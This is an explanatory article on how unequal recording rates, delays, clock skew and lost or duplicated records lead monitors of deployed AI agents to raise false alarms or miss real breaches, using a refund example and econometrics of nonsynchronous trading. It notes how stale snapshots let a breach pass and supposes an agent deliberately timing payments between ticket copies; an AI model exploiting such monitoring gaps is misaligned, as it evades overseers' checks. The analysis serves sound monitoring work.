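# How Mismatched Log Timing Misleads Monitors of Deployed AI Agents

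## What do an agent's logs record, and when?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on other computer systems to carry out a task. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes it as a loop in which a model decides on the next steps, the program carries them out, and the results feed the next decision. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual design into a model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. A deployed agent acts on live systems, where it can send mail, change a database or pay out money. Steinder and Franke point out that many of these steps are irreversible, which is a good reason to keep records and have a person or program check them.

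A monitor is any program, model or person that reads an agent's records and decides whether the agent broke a rule. It rarely observes the act itself, so it must work out what happened by joining records that different programs wrote at different moments. Even when every record is accurate, the monitor can join them wrongly and report a breach that never happened or miss a real one. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens to monitors of AI agents. Researchers have measured some parts of the mechanism in agents. Evidence for other parts comes from finance and distributed computing, where researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, and the remaining parts can be worked out with arithmetic.

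We use one invented example throughout. A company lets an agent pay refunds, but only while the customer's ticket is approved. A ticket system stores the approvals, a separate service handles the payments, and the monitor receives a copy of the tickets' state at the start of every minute.

### The record streams

A model cannot open a file or move money itself, so it makes a tool call by writing a short structured instruction. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) gives the example of a request to read a README file, which contains an identifier, the name of the tool and its arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the instruction and sends the result back to the model. A single call therefore involves several events (the model writes the instruction, the harness starts the tool, an outside system changes, the result comes back), and each may leave a record in a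 different place.

Every record also has an event time *e*, when the event happened, and an arrival time *a*, when the record reached the monitor. These are related by *a* = *e* + *d*, where *d* is the delay. Since *d* varies from stream to stream, records can arrive in a different order from the events.

The transcript contains the user's request, the model's replies, and the tool results that the harness feeds back. Each message triggers a record, so the transcript grows in bursts and stops growing while a tool runs, however long that takes. It is valuable because it includes the agent's stated reasons, but monitors often don't have access to it. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports that when the software company began recording what its developers' coding agents did, it left out prompts and model responses to protect privacy.

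Elastic collected tool calls, over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Its recorder is a small script that the coding tool Cursor runs at fixed points, including once before a shell command and once after. The script approves the command before writing anything to disk, so that a logging failure can't hold up the agent. The command may therefore already be running when the script writes the entry meant to precede it. Elastic's sample log line has a timestamp in whole seconds, which is too coarse to order two calls within the same second. The script writes each line to a file on the laptop, and a separate program sends it to the central store.

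The completion record shows that the call ended, but not whether the work succeeded. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose build finishes although the software still has bugs. Similarly, a payment service could return "accepted" some time before any money moves.

In one sample record from Holmwood's tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the event happened at 03:48:23.390 and the receiver logged it at 03:48:24.427, a delay of 1.04 seconds. Holmwood had set the agent to send its logs once a second to a receiver on the same machine, so most of the delay was probably the wait for the next send. This is only one record from one computer, and a deployment with a longer sending interval or a congested network would have longer delays.

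Operating systems log far more events than agents do. The system can write a record whenever a process starts, a file opens or a program makes a network connection, whether or not an agent was involved. In Holmwood's control run, the agent made a single tool call, which wrote one line of text to a file. The agent's log held two records of the call, one for the decision to use the tool and one for the result. The Windows log held around 900 events, even though Holmwood was capturing only process events.

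The times in that run fit together well once the two logs are put in the same time zone. The agent's log records the result at 23.642 seconds past the minute with a duration of 373 milliseconds, which implies a start at about 23.269. Windows recorded the first process at 23.284 and the command itself at 23.534, both within that span. But the agent logged its times in UTC and Windows used local time, seven hours behind, so a program that ignored the offset would place the result seven hours after the command. The Windows events also carried no tool-call identifier, so Holmwood had to put a marker in the command's text to match the two logs. The Windows event times are very precise, but the events became readable only after Holmwood had stopped the capture and converted the file.

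Ordinary agents don't insert markers. AgentSight, a recording tool built by Zheng and colleagues, links system events to model output by timing, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, by which process started which, and by matches between the response and the arguments of later system calls. If a tool starts too late for the window, AgentSight has to rely on the other two methods.

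Snapshots work differently from all of these, because a clock triggers them and events do not. A snapshot is a copy of a system's state taken at intervals, and it contains nothing about what happened in between. Suppose the system makes a copy every *T* seconds and each copy takes *L* seconds to reach the monitor. At time *t* the newest copy the monitor holds dates from

*s* = *T* × ⌊(*t* − *L*) / *T*⌋

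where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The copy's age, *t* − *s*, is at least *L* and always less than *T* + *L*. For the tickets *T* is 60. If *L* were 5, then at 12:01:03 the monitor would still be working from the 12:00:00 copy, by then 63 seconds old. Changes that cancel out within a minute leave no mark at all: a ticket that loses its approval at 12:00:15 and regains it at 12:00:45 looks, in the copies, as if nobody had touched it.

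The last stream consists of the monitor's own verdicts, which exist only once the monitor has finished judging, and that can take a while. In AgentSight, a second language model assesses the joined records, and Zheng and colleagues run this step asynchronously because of its cost and latency. An alert stamped 12:03 may therefore concern a payment made at 12:00:20, and an investigator who looks for misconduct at 12:03 will be looking at the wrong time. To be usable, a verdict record needs the payment's event time and the time of the ticket copy the monitor used. Without the latter, nobody can check afterwards whether the monitor was working from old information.

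### Two refunds

In both cases below, the monitor compares each payment with the newest copy of the ticket. To isolate the effect of the copying interval, we assume that every record arrives instantly, all clocks agree and no records are lost.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy at 12:00:00 | not approved | approved |
| Change to the ticket | approval at 12:00:10 | approval withdrawn at 12:00:30 |
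| Payment | 12:00:20 | 12:00:40 |
| True state at payment | approved | not approved |
| State the monitor uses | not approved, 20 seconds old | approved, 40 seconds old |
| Result | proper payment flagged | breach passed |
| Copy at 12:01:00 | approved | not approved |

Case A is a false alarm, in which the monitor flags a permitted action as misbehavior. Case B is a missed violation, in which the monitor does not flag a real breach. In both cases, the 12:00:00 copy had become stale state by the time of the payment, meaning that it was correct when the system made it but was no longer true. The apparent breach in case A and the apparent compliance in case B are sampling artifacts, patterns that come from how and when the records were made and not from what the agent did.

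Waiting for the next copy would only partly help the monitor. In case A, the 12:01:00 copy reads "approved", so approval came at some point during the minute, but the copy doesn't show whether it came before or after the payment at 12:00:20. If approval had come at 12:00:30, the refund would have been a real breach, and the monitor would have exactly the same records. Case B has the same problem in reverse, since a withdrawal at 12:00:50 would have made the payment proper. The monitor can tell these histories apart only if it has a record of the change itself, with its time.

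### Five faults

Infrequent copying alone can produce both errors, but it is one of five faults that can affect the records: different rates, delivery delay, clock skew, lost records and duplicated records. It helps to distinguish them because fixing one may not fix another; copying the tickets every second, for example, won't correct a wrong clock.

The problem with the table is that its sources report at different rates. The payment service writes a record at each payment, while the ticket system's state reaches the monitor once a minute. Holmwood's run is a measured example of the same problem, with two agent records against some 900 system events.

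Delivery delay can cause the same false alarm even without snapshots. If the ticket system logs every change with the correct time but those records take 15 seconds to arrive, the 12:00:10 approval reaches the monitor at 12:00:25, five seconds after the payment. A monitor that judges the payment immediately raises an alarm. Waiting does prevent this false alarm, because the late record carries the correct event time. Some delay is deliberate. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, makes a program called the Collector that gathers records and passes them on. OpenTelemetry (2026) explains that the Collector batches records into requests large enough to compress well and to spread the overhead of each round trip across many records. As a result, a record may wait until its batch is sent.

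Clock skew, the difference between the times two machines' clocks show at the same moment, introduces errors into the timestamps themselves. If the payment service's clock runs 15 seconds behind the ticket system's, the service logs the 12:00:20 payment as 12:00:05, apparently before the 12:00:10 approval. Waiting for more entries doesn't help, because both systems have already logged every event. Establishing the order of events across machines takes evidence other than timestamps.

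Lost records are hard to notice because a missing record looks much like a period when nothing happened. During Elastic's rollout, the recorder did nothing on machines where Cursor was already open, because Cursor reads its recording settings only at startup. Until someone restarted the program, no data came in, even though the deployment was reported as successful everywhere. Elastic also chose to let the agent carry on if the recorder fails, so that a bug loses a log line instead of interrupting a developer's work. That is sensible for a company that wants its staff to keep the tool installed, but it leaves gaps in the records a monitor relies on. Losses may also be heaviest during the worst incidents. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a blog post about running that program, warns that the Collector can start dropping records when traffic surges and memory fills up.

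Duplicated records can instead make the count too high. A sender that gets no acknowledgement may send the same record again, and a payment record that arrives twice can look like two refunds on one approval. Overlapping recorders can also inflate the count. In Elastic's setup, one successful shell command can produce three lines: one before it runs, one after, and one from the general rule that logs any successful tool call. It is easy to tell which records belong to the same call if they share an identifier, but otherwise monitors have to guess.

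### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to supply shared identifiers and common field names. Their basic unit is the span, the record of one timed step, and the linked spans of one task form a trace. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the usual trace as a tree, with a span for the agent's run at the top and spans for model calls and tool calls beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines a span that records an agent's creation, and an identifier that links the messages of one conversation.

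The standard software normally sends a span only after the span ends, so the span for the whole run, which starts first, arrives last. A monitor that relies on spans gets no record of a slow payment call until the call is over. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, says that the span for a model call should include any automatic retries. The span can therefore start well before the attempt that succeeded.

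The trace includes message content and tool-call arguments only if the operator turns them on. Holloran gives good reasons for this default, including personal data and the size of prompts. The refund monitor's trace could therefore show that the payment tool ran at 12:00:20 but not which ticket it paid.

The conventions are not settled. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice, and on 4 December 2026 Holloran reported that everything there was still marked "Development", meaning field names could still change. Greptime's (2026) version history shows that one release replaced the field for the model's provider. A monitor still searching for the old name would find nothing in the newer records, which has the same effect as a lost-record fault. The next release added an event for evaluation results, which could plausibly hold a monitor's verdicts.

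Adoption is running ahead of the standard. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic opened trace export for Claude-based agents as a public beta in October, and Microsoft documents that its Agent Framework emits records under the same conventions. However, covering each new framework still takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026).

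The most useful recent change for joining records is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools. According to AAIF, the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 standardizes the names used to send a trace's identifiers with a tool call. One trace can then follow the call into the tool's server and on to whatever that server contacts, if every program along the way takes part. The trace would not cover a ticket system that a supervisor updates by hand. The refund monitor could therefore have a complete, correctly timed trace of the payment, including its arguments, and still be comparing it with a copy of the ticket from 12:00:00.

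## How can unequal recording rates make one event seem to cause or anticipate another?

Financial economists found this problem in stock prices. A share's "daily price" is usually the price of its last trade that day. For a large, heavily traded company, that trade may come seconds before the market closes, while a small company's last trade may come at eleven in the morning. Suppose good news for both companies breaks at three in the afternoon. The large company's recorded price rises the same day. Nobody trades the small company's shares again until the next morning, so its recorded price rises a day late. Over many such days, the large company's price changes seem to predict the small company's, although the news changes the value of both at the same time.

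Economists call this problem nonsynchronous trading, in which prices recorded for the same moment come from trades made at different moments. The small company's closing price is stale state, like an old copy of a refund ticket. The apparent prediction is a lead-lag pattern, meaning that one series appears to move before another, but here the pattern is purely a sampling artifact.

### Correcting for stale prices

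Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *An Econometric Analysis of Nonsynchronous Trading*, name Fisher (1966) as perhaps the first to recognize the importance of stale prices. Fisher found that the returns of a stock index (its percentage changes) are autocorrelated, meaning that they correlate with their own earlier values. Stale prices can produce this autocorrelation because an index averages many prices. Good news raises the fresh prices today and the stale ones tomorrow, so one rise in the index tends to follow another.

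Later work examined beta, the standard measure of how strongly a share responds to the market. A beta of 1.5 means the share tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. The obvious way to estimate it is to regress the share's daily returns on the index's returns for the same days. If the share's price is often stale, part of its response shows up in the next day's return, and the estimate is too low.

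Scholes and Williams (1977), in *Estimating betas from nonsynchronous data*, corrected for this with three separate regressions. They compare the share's return with the index's return on the day before, the same day and the day after, and combine the three slopes:

*β* = (*b*₋₁ + *b*₀ + *b*₊₁) / (1 + 2*ρ*)

*ρ* is the correlation between the index's returns on neighboring days. Dividing by 1 + 2*ρ* corrects for this correlation, which makes the three slopes partly count the same movement more than once. The day-before slope, the lag term, picks up news that reached the share's price late. The day-after slope, the lead term, picks up news that reached the index late. Tomorrow's index can't move today's price, but the index is an average of partly stale prices, so a share that trades right up to the close can reflect today's news before the index does.

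Dimson (1979) instead put several earlier and later index returns into a single regression and added up their coefficients, which allows for shares that go untraded for days. *A Bias-Correcting Procedure For Beta Estimation* describes both this method and the Scholes-Williams method as combining leading and lagged coefficients. Lee and Cheung (1982) argue in *Alternative errors-in-variables beta estimates and their implications to capital asset pricing determination* that the Scholes-Williams estimate does not converge on the true value.

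Fresher prices don't always improve the simple same-day estimate of beta. According to Vijh (1994), Scholes and Williams predict that more trading raises the measured beta of a share that trades less often than the market average and lowers it for one that trades more often. A same-day comparison works best when the prices of the share and the index are about equally stale. By analogy, two slow logs with the same delay may be easier for a monitor to compare than a slow log and a fast one.

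### The model

Lo and MacKinlay set out to calculate how large these false patterns can be. In their model each share *i* has a true return in every period, which nobody observes directly:

*R*ᵢ(*t*) = *μ*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*Λ*(*t*) + *ε*ᵢ(*t*)

The first term is the share's average return. *Λ*(*t*) is news that affects all shares, *β*ᵢ is how strongly this share responds to it, and *ε*ᵢ(*t*) is news about this company alone. Both kinds of news are independent from one period to the next, so true returns don't predict later true returns.

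In each period there is a probability *p*ᵢ that nobody trades the share, regardless of the news or what happened in earlier periods. The recorded return is then zero. When somebody does trade it, the recorded return is the sum of the true returns since the last trade. If the true returns in periods 3, 4 and 5 are +2, −1 and +3, but the share trades only in the last of these periods, the recorded returns are 0, 0 and +4. On average a share goes *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) periods without a trade, which is one period when *p*ᵢ is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.9.

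Now take market-wide news in period *t* and ask when it enters the record of another share, *j*. It enters *n* periods late only if nobody trades *j* in period *t* or in any later period before *t* + *n*, and somebody trades it in period *t* + *n*. That requires *n* misses followed by a trade, with probability (1 − *p*ⱼ)*p*ⱼⁿ. Share *i* records the same news on time with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the main part of the connection between *i*'s record now and *j*'s record *n* periods later. There is a smaller part too, because *i*'s record may contain older news that *j* has also missed so far. Adding this in divides the product by 1 − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. With *σ*² for the variance of the market-wide news, the cross-covariance (how far the two recorded returns move together at that distance in time) is

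Cov[*i* at *t*, *j* at *t* + *n*] = *β*ᵢ*β*ⱼ*σ*² × (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ)/(1 − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) × *p*ⱼⁿ

Swapping the two shares changes only the last factor, which becomes *p*ᵢⁿ. If we divide the lead of *i* over *j* by the lead of *j* over *i*, everything else cancels and the ratio is (*p*ⱼ/*p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The same ratio holds for the correlations.

Let *p*ᵢ = 0.1 and *p*ⱼ = 0.5. For simplicity, suppose both betas are 1, average returns are zero, and there is no company-specific news. The true correlation is then 1 within a period and 0 between periods, but the recorded correlations are quite different.

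| Lag in periods | *i* now, *j* later | *j* now, *i* later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.047 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.005 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.0005 | 125 |

At lag one, the share recorded more often seems to lead five times as strongly as the other, although neither leads. The same-period correlation has also dropped by more than half, which is related to the Epps effect, in which measured correlation falls as the measuring interval shrinks.

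Company-specific news weakens all of these correlations but does not change the ratio. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley, in *Portfolio size, non-trading frequency and portfolio return autocorrelation*, assume that a typical share's variance is four times that of the market-wide news. That would cut every correlation in the table to a quarter, so the lag-one figures would be about 0.06 and 0.01. Averaging over many shares removes most of the company-specific news, which makes the false pattern easier to see. A dashboard that adds up thousands of refunds could therefore show a clearer false lead than a handful of tickets would.

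The pattern can also pass a formal test of causation, the Granger test, in which one series "causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay (1997), in *The Econometrics of Financial Markets*, point out that in this model a constantly traded share Granger-causes an infrequently traded one, but not the reverse. The one-way result shows which series has gaps, although such a result would usually look like good evidence about which series drives the other.

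The table also shows why the beta corrections include leads and lags. The connection between the two shares is spread across periods, and the recorded correlations at all leads and lags add up to 1. Using only the same-period correlation, *j*'s beta relative to *i* would be 0.47. Adding one lag and one lead, as Scholes and Williams do, raises it to 0.76, and adding two more lags, following Dimson, raises it to 0.94. One lag isn't enough here because *j* can go several periods without a trade, whereas Scholes and Williams in effect assume that every share trades at least once in each period.

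A monitor could add up correlations in the same way to measure how closely payments and approvals are connected. It could not use the sum to determine which came first, because the sum combines real leads with false ones.

### From prices to agent records

The claim that this pattern occurs in AI agents' records is an inference from finance and arithmetic. In the refund example, a supervisor's decision to approve a refund both changes the ticket and prompts the agent to pay. The tool-call log records the payment at once, but the approval appears only in the next minute's copy of the tickets.

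Suppose that approvals fall evenly across the minute and the agent always pays each refund 10 seconds after its approval. An analyst dates each approval by the first copy that shows it. Any approval in the first 50 seconds of a minute then seems to come after its payment, so five out of six refunds appear in the wrong order. On average, payments seem to come 20 seconds before approvals when they really come 10 seconds after. From a month of these records, the analyst could easily conclude that the agent pays without permission and that supervisors approve the refunds afterwards to make the records look correct.

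The faster an agent acts on approvals, the more often it seems to pay before receiving them. If it takes *r* seconds to act on an approval and the copies come every *T* seconds, the share of payments that seem to come too early is 1 − *r*/*T*, as long as *r* is less than *T*. An agent that pays within one second would seem to act before the approval in 98% of cases. If the agent takes longer than *T* seconds to act, the reversal disappears.

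A change can also seem to come before the tool call that made it. A span usually arrives only after its tool call ends, so the outside system may report the change first. A monitor that reads records in the order they arrive could then fail to blame the agent for something it did.

Stock-market records sometimes reverse cause and effect in this way. A trade causes dealers to revise their quoted prices, but the exchange reports the trade late, so the official record shows the revision first. Campbell and colleagues describe how Hausman, Lo and MacKinlay (1992) dealt with this by matching each trade to a quote at least five seconds old. The cause here is delayed reporting rather than infrequent recording, but the effect is the same: dealers seem to have anticipated the trade.

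How well the model applies depends on what the slow log contains. In the model, the next recorded price reflects all the changes the record missed. A copied account balance works the same way, since the difference between two copies is the sum of the changes between them. Copies of a ticket's status don't recover missed changes, because each holds only the latest value. Lost tool-call records fit the model worst, because no later record makes up for them.

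The gaps also differ in timing. Trades in the model are random, so long delays are always possible. With *p*ⱼ at 0.5, one piece of news in 32 is delayed by five periods or more. Copying every minute delays news by anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds, with equal probability across that range, plus delivery time. The ratio (*p*ⱼ/*p*ᵢ)ⁿ therefore doesn't apply to a regular copying schedule, although the one-way lead does. If the copying job fails at random, with the same probability each minute, longer delays become gradually less likely, as in the model, but are measured in minutes.

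A more serious difficulty is the model's assumption that the gaps are unrelated to the news. Agent logs may well break this assumption, because losses can be heaviest during traffic surges, when agents are also likely to be busiest. Lo and MacKinlay raise a version of this problem for markets. If traders hold back because of what they know, the resulting pattern "may well be considered genuine", since it comes from economic behavior and not from bad measurement. Similarly, if an agent deliberately timed its payments to fall between ticket copies, the resulting pattern would reflect real misconduct as well as real gaps in the records.

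The amount of data also matters. Lo and MacKinlay used 25 years of prices and about a hundred shares in each group. A lead-lag ratio describes a pattern across many events, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether one particular payment came before its approval.

### How much of the pattern is false?

A recording gap may be able to produce a pattern without being its main cause. Economists debated this possibility for stock returns, and their reasoning is useful for anyone tempted to blame an alert on bad logs.

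Lo and MacKinlay sorted American shares into twenty groups by company size and examined their returns from 1962 to 1987. Large companies' returns tended to lead small companies' returns, which is the direction nontrading would produce. To test whether nontrading could also account for the size of the effect, they used the model to calculate how often shares would have to go untraded to produce the observed correlation, then compared that with how often shares actually went untraded.

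For a large group of shares with the same *p*, company-specific news averages out, and the correlation between one day's return and the next is simply *p*. The corresponding weekly figure, with five trading days in a week, is

*p*(1 − *p*⁵)² / [5(1 − *p*²) − 2*p*(1 − *p*⁵)]

The group of smallest companies had a weekly autocorrelation of 46%. Setting the formula equal to 0.46 gives *p* = 0.779, so nontrading could explain the whole pattern only if the average small company went untraded on nearly 78% of days, with an average gap of 3.5 days. Explaining the monthly returns would require nontrading on 86.2% of days and an average gap of 6.2 days. Actual nontrading was much lower. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley give about 27% for the smallest tenth of American companies, a figure that Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw used in their reply.

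If stale prices were responsible, the implied gaps should nearly disappear for larger companies, whose shares trade all day, but they shrank only slightly. For the second-largest group, the daily correlations still implied an average gap of about a third of a day, which Lo and MacKinlay considered much too long.

They also used the model to calculate how much weekly autocorrelation nontrading would produce in an index of all the shares. The result was between 1.4% and 7.5%, depending on how they estimated nontrading and which betas they assumed, while the observed autocorrelation was 30%. Campbell and colleagues repeated the calculation with data up to 1994 and got 1.4% to 5.9%, compared with an observed 21%. They concluded that nontrading was not an important source of false correlation in daily or longer returns.

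Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (1994), in *A Tale of Three Schools*, replied that earlier research had overstated the autocorrelations, and that institutional factors were their most likely source. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley report that 27% nontrading implies a weekly autocorrelation of 8.9% if every share has the same nontrading rate and beta. Boudoukh and colleagues kept the 27% average but varied the rate across shares. In their most extreme case, half the shares traded every day, a quarter went untraded on 43% of days, a fifth on 60%, and the last twentieth on 85%. The shares that traded least also had the highest betas, up to 2.8, so their prices reacted most strongly to news and reflected it latest. The implied autocorrelation doubled to 17.82%.

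The effect of staleness rises steeply as gaps get longer, so an average can understate the effect of a few very stale series. The same could apply to an agent's records if most systems report every second and one reports every ten minutes. Even so, reaching 17.82% takes a rather extreme mixture, and that is still less than two-fifths of the 46% that Lo and MacKinlay observed.

The size of the group also matters, because the formula assumes so many shares that company-specific news averages out. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley found that with only 20 shares, the 8.9% could fall to 5.7% when company-specific variance was high. An agent's records may come from even fewer streams, in which case the formula would be a poor guide to them.

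According to Kadlec and Patterson (1999), earlier studies attributed anywhere from 5% to 65% of the autocorrelation in returns to nonsynchronous trading, mainly because they made different assumptions about how long shares went untraded. Their paper, *A Transactions Data Analysis of Nonsynchronous Trading*, reduced the need for such assumptions by using the actual time of each share's last trade to simulate the recorded prices. The simulated weekly returns had about a quarter of the observed autocorrelation. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley report that the proportion was more than half for daily returns. The higher daily figure fits the model, in which false correlation fades as the measuring interval gets longer, and suggests that false correlation could be a particular problem for monitors that compare events seconds apart.

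Economists still disagreed about the remainder. In *Behavioralize This!*, Ahn, Boudoukh and colleagues compared stock indexes with futures, which are contracts on the value of the whole index. A futures contract has a single price, so it doesn't average stale prices from many companies. Across 24 contracts in 15 countries, index returns tended to be positively autocorrelated, while futures returns had almost no autocorrelation. This difference was most common when trading volume was low. Ahn and colleagues concluded that the mechanics of trading explain the pattern better than investor psychology does. This supports the earlier position of Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, although trading mechanics include more than missed trades.

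*New Trading Practices and Short-run Market Efficiency* reports that the 15-minute returns of several American indexes went from highly autocorrelated to practically uncorrelated between 1983 and 1989. It attributes the decline to new trading practices that helped the market process news faster, and finds that neither nontrading nor prices bouncing between buyers' and sellers' quotes explains it. This suggests that part of the earlier lag was real and came from information spreading more slowly.

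Kadlec and Patterson's estimate seems the most reliable of these because it uses the times at which trades happened. By that estimate, stale prices explain a substantial share of the pattern at weekly intervals, but well short of all of it. The required-gap calculation also works for an alert about an agent. If payments seem to come three minutes before approvals, and copies arrive every minute without fail, the copying schedule alone can't explain the gap.

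## Why can an action and its effect look unrelated?

Gaps in the records can also hide a real connection. If an account's balance changes as soon as an agent moves money, an investigator would expect changes in the two logs to be correlated. Over short intervals they may be correlated only weakly, because the logs rarely get new records at the same moment.

This is the Epps effect, which *Comovements in Stock Prices in the Very Short Run* (Epps, 1979) reported for the share prices of companies in one industry. Epps used four American stocks and intervals as short as ten minutes, according to *On covariance estimation of non-synchronously observed diffusion processes* (Hayashi and Yoshida, 2005). *Time scales involved in market emergence* (Kwapień, Drożdż and Speth) reports that the companies were car makers and the prices came from a few months of 1971.

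In later American data, from 1997 to 1999, Kwapień and colleagues found that the correlation between Chevron and Exxon shares was small at one-minute intervals but 0.65 at one-day intervals.

### How filling the gaps weakens a correlation

To compare two irregular logs, an analyst usually divides time into equal intervals and fills each gap with the last recorded value. An interval without a new record then shows a change of zero. The measured covariance is based on the products of the two logs' changes, so, as Hayashi and Yoshida point out, an interval adds to it only if both logs have a new record in it. As the intervals get shorter, few contain new records from both logs, and nearly all the products are zero.

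Suppose only one agent moves money into and out of an account. One log records the running total of the agent's transfers and the other records the account's balance, so the true correlation between their changes is 1. Each log adds records at random moments at an average rate *λ* (a Poisson process), independently of the other log and of the transfers. We also assume that one transfer doesn't help predict the next.

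Over an interval of length *Δ*, the filled transfer log shows the change between its last record before the interval began and its last record before the interval ended. The filled balance log shows the same for its own records. The two changes therefore cover slightly different stretches of time, and only transfers made during the overlap appear in both. Each stretch has an average length of *Δ*, so the fraction of the correlation that remains is the average length of the overlap divided by *Δ*.

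To find the shared time, consider a moment *u* seconds before the end of the interval. Both stretches include it if each log gets at least one record in those *u* seconds, which has probability (1 − e^(−*λu*))². The stretches can also share time from before the interval began. For a moment *u* seconds before the start, neither log may get a record until the interval starts, and both must get one during it. The probability of that is e^(−2*λu*)(1 − e^(−*λΔ*))². Integrating both expressions over all such moments gives an average shared time of *Δ* − (1 − e^(−*λΔ*))/*λ*. Dividing by *Δ*, we get

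measured correlation = true correlation × [1 − (1 − e^(−*λΔ*))/(*λΔ*)]

*Financial correlations at ultra-high frequency* (Mastromatteo, Marsili and Zoi, 2010) and *Using the Epps effect to detect discrete processes* (Chang, Pienaar and Gebbie, 2020) derive the same formula. In it, *λΔ* is the length of the interval divided by the mean gap between records.

| Interval, in mean gaps | Share of the true correlation |
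|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

If each log gets a record once a minute on average, one-minute intervals give a correlation of 0.37. The transfers then seem to explain only about 14% of the variation in the balance (the square of 0.37), and an investigator could reasonably suspect that somebody else has access to the account. The correlation doesn't reach 0.9 until the intervals are ten minutes long.

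Perfecting only the agent's own transfer log, which is probably the easiest to improve, leaves the correlation at 0.37 if the balance log still gets a record once a minute on average. The transfer log then covers exactly the interval, so the lost time is the age of the newest balance record at the end of the interval, or the whole interval if no balance record arrived. This averages (1 − e^(−*λΔ*))/*λ*, the same loss as before. Partly improving the transfer log works slightly better. If it has three times as many records as the balance log, the correlation rises to about 0.45. As with the beta estimates, it helps if both series are about equally stale.

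When copies arrive on a fixed schedule instead, the loss of correlation depends on how the analyst's intervals line up with them. If the balance is copied every minute, the intervals are one minute long and the transfer log is perfect, no correlation is lost when the intervals start and end exactly at the copies. A quarter of it is lost when they end 15 seconds after each copy.

An analyst who knows the record times can reverse the calculation. Chang and colleagues estimate the average overlap directly from those times, without assuming a Poisson process, and divide the measured correlation by it. This also magnifies random error. When the measurement interval is a tenth of the mean gap between records, the analyst has to multiply the measured correlation and its error by about 20.

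### How much of the effect this explains in markets

Kwapień and colleagues tested the explanation by discarding every trade in one stock that did not fall within the same second as a trade in the other. This nearly doubled the one-minute correlation between Citigroup and General Electric, and raised the one-second correlation between Dell and Intel about tenfold. It also removed much of the data, cutting General Electric from 4,240 trades a day to 440.

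Gaps between trades don't seem to fully explain the effect. By the formula, the correlation reaches 63% of its final value at about 2.5 times the average gap between trades, so trading five times as often should cut that time to a fifth. Tóth and Kertész (2007), in *The Epps effect revisited*, checked this on New York data from 1993 to 2003, when trading became roughly five to ten times as frequent. The time fell only from 920 seconds to 800 for Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and it rose from 800 to 1,060 for Merck and Johnson & Johnson. Tóth and Kertész attribute the remaining delay to the time people need to react to news.

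Mastromatteo and colleagues separated the effect of record times from real delay in New York stock data from 2003. They compared the ten most traded stocks in a group of 100 with the ten least traded. The busier stocks seemed to lead by 8.6 seconds on average, but correcting for the record times reduced this to 2.1 seconds. The correlation between stocks was still spread over lags of around ten seconds, so some of the Epps effect was real delay.

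Other estimates give record timing a larger role. Münnix (2010) found that correcting for trade times and price rounding removes a large part of the effect. *A closer look at the Epps effect* (Renò, 2003) attributes most of it to unmatched record times and real leads and lags. These results are compatible because the formula matters most at intervals close to the gap between records. If two stocks trade every few seconds but their correlation takes fifteen minutes to build up, something else must be causing the delay.

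### The Hayashi-Yoshida estimator

Hayashi and Yoshida's method works without equal intervals. It multiplies each change between consecutive records in one log by each change in the other log whose time interval overlaps, then adds up the products.

In a small example, the agent makes five transfers over one minute, in thousands of dollars: +3 at 5 seconds, +1 at 15, +3 at 24, −1 at 35 and +2 at 50. Both logs start at zero and have five records each.

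| Transfer log: time | Total | Change | Balance log: time | Balance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 | |
| 8 | 3 | +3 | 12 | 3 | +3 |
| 22 | 4 | +1 | 26 | 7 | +4 |
| 41 | 6 | +2 | 45 | 6 | −1 |
| 60 | 8 | +2 | 60 | 8 | +2 |

The first transfer change covers seconds 0 to 8 and overlaps only the first balance change, giving a product of 3 × 3 = 9. The second transfer change covers seconds 8 to 22. It overlaps the first balance change, which ends at 12 seconds, and the next one, giving 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 4 = 4. The third transfer change overlaps the second and third balance changes, giving 8 and −2, and the fourth overlaps the last two, giving −2 and 4. These products sum to 24.

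The true figure is the sum of the squared transfers, 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 4, which is also 24. An exact match is luck with so few records, but the method gives the right answer on average. Every moment falls within exactly one change in each log, and those two changes necessarily overlap, so the sum includes the square of each transfer exactly once. The other products pair unrelated transfers and cancel out over many records.

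Filling the same logs forward at ten-second intervals gives a sum of only 6. For example, the +3 at 5 seconds appears in the transfer log's first interval and the balance log's second, so its product is zero in both intervals.

Hayashi and Yoshida turn the sum into a correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two logs' summed squared changes. Here that gives 24/√(18 × 30), or 1.03, but a real correlation can't exceed 1. They acknowledge this drawback and suggest capping the result at 1. According to *Asymptotically uniformly most powerful tests for diffusion processes with nonsynchronous observations* (2025), the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving the error takes about four times as many records.

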